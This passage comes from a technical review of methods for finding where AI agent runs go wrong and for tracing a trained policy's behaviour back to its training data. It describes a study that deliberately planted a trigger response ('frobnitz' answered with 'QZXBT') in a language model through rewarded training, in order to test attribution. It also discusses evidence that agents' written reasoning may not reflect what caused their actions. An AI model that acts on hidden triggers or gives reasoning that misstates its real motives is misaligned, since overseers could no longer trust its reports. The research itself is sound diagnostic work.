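| TRAIL, Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL, GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |

The improvement came from searching with Opus 4.8, but reconsidering worked just as well as searching with GPT-5.5 on the longest runs. On TRAIL, the extra turns raised Opus 4.8's average cost per run from $1.59 to $3.43. Taking a majority vote over four separate readings cost $6.52 and scored only 0.430, lower than a single reading.

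The extra turns lowered scores on short logs. GPT-5.5's score on the generated teams in Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had already read nearly everything, so the repeated challenges mostly led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

### Restarting the agent from its own steps

All these scores measure agreement with a label that someone chose by reading or planted on purpose. Shen and colleagues instead measured where the agent's chance of success went. They took a failed run, restored the situation after a given step, and let the same agent continue many times with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the value of that point in the run:

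V(hₜ) = probability of success when the agent continues from hₜ

The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Over a whole failed run, the losses add up to the chance of success at the start. Here are two invented runs of five steps:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60% | 60% | 55% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Run B | 60% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

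Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half the loss. Run A is a cliff because it loses 45 of its 60 points at step 3. If an error message appears at step 5, it is a symptom of what went wrong at step 3. Run B never loses more than 15 points at once, so it is an erosion and has no clearly decisive step.

The real runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which an agent has to repair existing software and automatic tests check the result. The agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and had up to 100 steps. It tried each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. If the agent never solves a task, its chance of success is zero from the start, so no step can lower it. The same is true of the invented cooling plant, whose policy always ends in a breach with those five loads. Shen and colleagues used the 21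 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times, which gave them 47 failed runs they could rebuild exactly.

They restarted each run eight times from points five or ten steps apart, located the largest drops in the chance of success more precisely, and then restarted the run up to 32 times on either side of the largest drop. They also looked for the point of no return, after which they could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success was below 15 percent. Each run required an average of 331 continuations.

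Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The largest drop typically came about a quarter of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, though the search itself did not look like an error. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did.

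### Judges checked against the restarts

Shen and colleagues had four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. This produced 162 labels and 26 answers of "no mistake". Only 7 labels were on the step where the agent's chance of success fell most, and at 107 of the labelled steps it did not fall at all. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in, while a human annotator did so in only 1. Of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers tested, 5 showed no fall in the chance of success.

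Those two thirds of the labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the restart test compares an action with what the same agent usually does in that situation. If the agent nearly always misreads a certain error message, its chances of success are already poor when the message appears, and the misreading hardly lowers them. Correcting the misreading might still save the run, so the step would count as decisive in Who&When. The agent may also later repair a first mistake.

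The judges' labels were a poor guide to when to restart, however. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller abandoned a run partway and restarted the task with the remaining steps. Restarting where the measured curve favoured it raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because this interrupted successful runs, which the calculation assumed a controller using the curves would never do. In 240 real restarts at the points the curves favoured, the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent had it carried on.

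The restart test is also unreliable at identifying a single step. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time, because a run often has several small drops of similar size. It finds the point of no return more reliably. A second, weaker agent gave similar results, with 20 cliffs and 40 erosions, but both agents used models from the same family on the same kind of task.

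### Correcting one step and running on

*AgenTracer* (2025) produced more than 2,000 runs with known faulty steps by using counterfactual replays to correct failed runs and by planting errors in successful ones. A small judge trained on these runs can look for the faulty step in a new log without running anything. In the comparison by Bakish and colleagues, the judge found the exact step in 37.3 percent of the generated teams' runs and 20.7 percent of Magentic-One's.

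Xia and colleagues object that changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so repeated tests may identify different steps as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* partly addresses this by sampling repeatedly and comparing failure rates. Xia and colleagues' own method, AgentLocate, avoids re-running. It has three evaluators check a judge's answer and vote, weighted by their confidence, and then trains the judge on the results. With a small model, it found the faulty agent in 69.0 percent and the faulty step in 38.1 percent of test runs from the generated teams. On Magentic-One it took 315 seconds and cost $0.15, training included, against 6,752 seconds and $3.20 for AgenTracer.

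Correcting an action can show that the run was still salvageable, but someone has to supply the better action. Restarting the agent doesn't require one and shows how far this particular agent's chances of success fell, but it takes hundreds of continuations. Both methods require a situation that can be restored. Shen and colleagues managed this for 74 percent of the runs they tried, in sealed software environments. Once an agent has sent an email or placed an order, the situation can't be restored in the same way, and reading the log may be the only option.

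Judges' readings of a run also can't easily direct the more resource-intensive tests. When Shen and colleagues simulated a search that began at a judge's label, the label was right in 40 of 940 attempts, and the search took nearly as much work as before. Judges can still help with repairs. Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnoses into written advice and had the agents try the same tasks again, which improved success by 10.8 percent on average. A useful explanation gives an agent an advantage over simply starting again, even if the explanation is slightly wrong about which step was at fault.

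### Whether the written reasons produced the action

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning treats it as evidence of why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues warned in 2025 that this reasoning does not always match what caused the action, and the 2026 studies of failed runs provide some indirect evidence for this.

Agents seem to rarely contradict their own text within a step, for instance by doing something other than what they had just announced. Among the critical errors that Qi and colleagues classified, 98.7 percent in the tool-using runs and 97.5 percent in the programming runs conflicted with the task or with earlier events. That leaves at most 1.3 and 2.5 percent in which a step conflicted with its own text. But as with the driving models that explain their manoeuvres, text that matches the action may still not give the real reason for it.

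The timing of the written reasons can also mislead. In four runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the chance of success usually fell when the agent turned to a wrong diagnosis, often while opening a file or running a small test. The GPT-6 judges instead marked the step where the agent stated the diagnosis in full. Even if that statement was sincere, an investigator who took it as the moment of decision would examine the wrong step.

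Some of the reasoning may also be missing. Raj and colleagues note that many commercial models don't output the text they generate while thinking. An error may occur in that text and become visible only later, so the researchers describe their diagnoses as covering the observable record. The restart study avoided this problem by running its agent with thinking mode switched off, but it therefore doesn't show how models that think at length would behave.

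The restart method could test the agent's stated reasons directly, as it did for the driving models. An investigator would restore the run just after the agent wrote that the fault was in the date code, replace that sentence with a different diagnosis, and let the agent continue many times. If it still searched the date code about as often as before, the sentence probably had little influence on the search. If the searches followed the new diagnosis, the agent acts on what it has written, though the investigator would still not know what made it write the original sentence.

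## Tracing a policy's behaviour back to its training data

The replays of the invented plant's run traced the fault to the rule, which is safe only at low load. An engineer can fix a handwritten rule by editing it. If a neural network had learned the same behaviour, its developers would want to know which training data produced it, because retraining on the same data would probably bring the fault back. They could try to find that data with data attribution, which scores each piece of training data by how much it contributed to a behaviour.

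The most direct test is to remove some data, train again and see whether the policy still makes the same choice. Developers can do this if the data is a fixed set of recordings, but it is much harder if the policy collected the data itself.

### Retraining without one kind of experience

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded trajectories, such as an old controller's logs. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would change the policy's action in a given situation. Even 60 trajectories have more than a billion billion subsets, so nobody can try them all. The researchers instead remove groups of similar trajectories:

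1. A sequence model, a network trained to process data in order, turns every observation, action and reward in a trajectory into a list of numbers. The average of these lists represents the trajectory.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar averages and decides how many groups there should be.
3. The researchers leave out one group and train a new policy on the rest, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights. They repeat this for every group.
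4. They check what each new policy would do in the situation they want to explain, and keep the groups whose removal changed the action most.
5. If several groups tie, they choose the one whose removal changed the data set as a whole least, which they measure by combining the trajectories' numbers into one summary.

Suppose the invented plant's logs contain mild days, hot days and maintenance days, and the method trains three more policies, each without one type of day. The original policy runs two chillers in a given situation. If only the policy trained without the hot days runs one chiller in that situation, the method attributes the original policy's use of a second chiller to the hot days.

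Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Trajectories | Groups, each needing a new policy | Actions that changed when one group was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with lava | 60 | 10 | 2 to 14% |
| Seaquest, the submarine game | 717 | 8 | 90 to 94% |
| Half-cheetah, the simulated robot | 1,000 | 10 | Measured on a different scale |

Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as falling into the lava or refilling the submarine's oxygen. In one half-cheetah example, the method traced a set of joint forces, which only an expert could interpret, to recordings of the robot getting up from the floor.

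The grid-world results are the easiest to believe, because most removals changed little and only three of the ten groups ever received an attribution. In Seaquest, removing any one group changed at least 90 percent of actions. Two policies choosing at random among the game's 18 moves would disagree about 94 percent of the time, so a changed action is weak evidence that the missing group mattered. The published tables don't include a comparison with removing random trajectories, which would have shown how much the policy changes regardless of which group is removed. Because so many actions changed, the tie-breaker probably decided many of the attributions. The five groups that the method named most often were the five whose removal changed the data summary least.

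The researchers also write that the original policy's expected return matched or exceeded that of every retrained policy, but their tables show two exceptions in Seaquest and three in half-cheetah. They repeated the Seaquest test with another training algorithm and found that similar groups mattered. However, the second table has the same eight rates of changed actions as the first, to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

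In a study of ten people who knew the grid world well, participants picked the attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70 percent of the time. This shows that the attributions often match what people expect, but not that they are faithful. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study with the same main title, repeated the human study with 20 people and only partly confirmed the original claims. Some of the code and training details were missing. The researchers also note that the method attributes each action to just one group, even if several contributed.

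Removing one group of trajectories at a time has the same weakness as blurring one part of a screen. If two groups teach the same behaviour, the policy can learn it from either, so removing one changes nothing. Long trajectories are also a problem because one recording can contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes actions to shorter segments.

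Most of the work is in training eight or ten extra policies. Developers can then use them to explain any action the original policy takes, but only for that version of it. BCOOLER's networks changed every day, so its engineers would have had to train a new set for each day whose actions they wanted to explain.

### When the policy collects its own data

In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts, learns from the results and acts again. If developers remove one record, the policy learns something slightly different, takes different actions and collects different data from then on. A proper test of that record's influence would have to rerun everything that came after it.

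Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, consider that this takes too much computation, so they limit the analysis to one round of training. They use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that collects a batch of records in each round and updates the policy on them. Each record includes an advantage, which estimates how much better the action was than what the policy would usually achieve in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

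Their score uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to increase some quantity fastest. For record zᵢ, the score is

Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the set of weights at step j of the round, L is the quantity that training is meant to increase, and f is the behaviour to be explained. The sum covers the steps that used the record. Suppose a policy has two weights, and the gradient for "run a second chiller" is (3, 1). A record that pushes the weights along (2, −1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so it made the policy more likely to run a second chiller. A record that pushes them along (−1, 1) scores −2, so it made the policy less likely to do so.

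To explain one action, Hu and colleagues set f to the logarithm of its probability. To find out which records helped or harmed performance, they use

f(θ) = average of log π_θ(a | s) × Â(s, a)

where Â is the estimated advantage and the average runs over the round's own records.

In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, so some good moves counted as bad and some bad ones as good. The researchers confirmed this by running the policy many times from the same states and measuring how well each action did. A developer could act on this result by checking the part of the training program that estimates advantages.

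In a highway simulation, they followed how the agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the records with the highest scores were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records came from situations that resembled following a car closely. Towards the end of training, nearly all scores were close to zero and mostly noise. An investigator who analysed only the last round could therefore miss the much earlier records from which the agent learned the behaviour.

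Hu and colleagues also tested the scores by deleting the records that scored as harmful and repeating the round from the same starting weights, which consistently produced a better policy. When they filtered records in every round, training needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match the ordinary method's performance. Deleting random records made training worse. They tried several deletion rates for each task and reported the best, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller gains. Filtering records while training a language model to write less toxic text cut total computing time to about a quarter.

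This is good evidence that the scores can identify harmful groups of records within a round, but it doesn't show how the final policy would have behaved without a particular record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", mainly because they can't follow a record's effect through the data the policy collects later.

### Two meanings of "without this record"

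*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals in which the learner sees a record but doesn't learn from it. Under replay, the learner then trains on the same later data as before, whereas under what Rege calls conditional intervention, the changed learner collects new data. The two give the same result when the data set is fixed.

A record's direct effect on the policy can also be harmful while its effect on later data collection is helpful. Suppose a faulty thermometer corrupted one record from a hot afternoon at the invented plant, so learning from that record makes the final policy slightly worse. But the record also led the controller to try two chillers on later hot days, and it learned a great deal from the data it collected then. In these invented figures, the controller's final score depends on whether it collected that data.

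| | Score after informative data | Score after uninformative data | Chance of informative data | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the record | 90 | 60 | 80% | 84 |
| Ignores it, later data stays the same | 92 | 62 | 80% | 86 |
| Ignores it, collects new data | 92 | 62 | 20% | 68 |

Replay suggests that the plant would have been 2 points better off without the record. If the controller collects new data, it ends up 16 points worse. Rege proves that the difference always has this form:

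full effect = expected replay effect + effect of the change in later data

In the example, that is 2 − 18 = −16. Rege also proves that the two effects can have opposite signs for a learner that chooses between two actions over two rounds. Rege explains this informally by saying that a reward of zero pushes the learner towards the better action. That doesn't fit the paper's worked example, where the learner's policy doesn't change after a reward of zero.

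More detailed replays can't give the full effect in general. Even if an analyst knew the probability of every possible continuation and the learner's response to each, they wouldn't know how a changed learner would alter the data it collects. But the analyst can calculate the full effect from logs if the learner influences later data only through its actions, and if the update rule and action probabilities are known. To do this, the analyst reweights the logged continuations. For example, if the original controller would have started a second chiller with a probability of 40 percent and the changed one with 10 percent, a continuation with that action counts a quarter as much.

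The logs must also include every action the changed controller might take, which is unlikely if the original always made the same choice in the same situation. The calculation can also fail if people react to the controller itself, for instance if operators change the building's heat load because they heard about a software update.

Replay becomes a good approximation when each update is small and the policy keeps a reasonable chance of taking every action. In an intermediate approach, the changed learner collects new data for a set number of rounds, then continues learning from the kind of data the original learner would have collected from that point on. Rege interprets the score from Hu and colleagues as a practical stand-in for a very short version of this approach. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to a record's effect on the next policy, but a much weaker guide to its effect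 on the policy a thousand rounds later.

### A planted behaviour

The way to test an attribution method is to use it on a behaviour whose cause is already known. Nautiyal did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) and released the test software as BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten examples introduced the link, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning then strengthened it. At each step, the model wrote four responses to each of four prompts. During the first 200 steps, about half the responses were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus.

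In an earlier, very similar experiment, Nautiyal checked that the bonus strengthened the behaviour. Retraining without the rewarded responses made the planted answer 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less frequent in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

Each method picked the same number of responses as had received the bonus. The table shows the share of each method's picks that were correct in three training runs that differed only in random seed.

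| Ranking | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Early steps only: best method aimed at the behaviour | 48.2% | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Early steps only: gradient size alone | 46.6% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Early steps only: chance | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |

In the first row, the targeted methods scored more than four times chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, with no information about QZXBT, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, every method was close to chance.

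The training algorithm, GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), explains much of this. It compares a group of responses to the same prompt, calculating each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses earn 8, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. If all four earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus created reward differences within groups, so steps with large gradients were often steps with a bonus. The methods identified when the model was learning, but not which responses it learned the behaviour from. They couldn't have done much better, because the gradients of all 16 responses in a step were combined into one.

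Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response and tested how often a method ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it from the same group. Guessing would be right half the time. In run 2, the main targeted method was right 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for gradient size alone and 72.4 percent for fluency, the probability the model assigned to its own text. By that stage, 82 to 93 percent of responses contained the word, so a response without it was easy to spot because it was unusual for the model.

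After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the targeted method scored 48.6, 62.4 and 62.9 percent in the three runs, and gradient size scored 72.6, 52.4 and 73.7 percent. When the model from run 1 wrote a fresh set of responses, the targeted method's score fell from 62.4 to 52.6 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. No run met the success standard Nautiyal had set in advance.

Nautiyal proposes these controls for future tests:

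- Rank the data by gradient size alone, and require a targeted method to do better.
- Work out the best achievable score beforehand. In the early steps, a perfect ranking of whole steps would have reached only 55 to 58 percent.
- Check that the gradients cover the relevant part of the model. An earlier version of the software kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which left out the planted word entirely.
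- Define the behaviour using text in which it really occurred. Gradients for QZXBT in real responses matched such a target in all three runs. They didn't match a target built from an artificial reply that began with the word.
- Compare the method with fluency, and correct for it.
- Repeat the test with several training runs and several sets of responses.

The match for the word itself suggests that scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole responses, though Nautiyal tested this on only one word.

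The study is a single-author preprint on one small model, and the gradient-size result depends on how GRPO scales its rewards, so that result may not carry over to PPO. A stand-in for the approach of Hu and colleagues found none of the rewarded responses, but it searched only recent data, and the bonus came early in training. This failure is not evidence against filtering within a round, which improved training when Hu and colleagues tried it. The planted behaviour is also unusually simple, since a text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the relevant responses. Investigators would most need attribution for behaviours that a text search cannot find, and these could well be harder to trace.

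### What an investigator may claim

If the method beats the simple controls, a high gradient score is evidence that a record pushed the policy towards an action during a particular part of training, but not that the policy would have acted differently without that record. An investigator can use the scores to shortlist records, then retrain without them and, for comparison, without the same amount of random data. Each version needs several runs, because even identical settings can produce quite different policies. In Nautiyal's three runs, the final models gave the planted answer to 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts.

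If the policy collected its own training data, the investigator's report should also state whether the retrained policy reused the original policy's later data or collected new data. Letting a retrained controller experiment on a real plant could be dangerous, so new data would usually have to come from a simulator.

These tests depend on what the developers kept. Nautiyal's training logs stored only hashes, short codes computed from the text, so the analysis of single responses had to use newly written responses. To trace a behaviour properly, investigators need the original records, the order in which training used them, and copies of the policy saved throughout training.

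Attribution also can't score experience that is missing from the training data. If the invented plant's controller had trained only on mild days, removing any group of those days would probably leave its dangerous rule unchanged, and no record would look responsible. The cooling engineers at the Trane sites had to work out for themselves that their old logs were uninformative. For the invented plant, the useful experiment would be to add hot days to the training data and see whether the controller learns to start the second chiller sooner.
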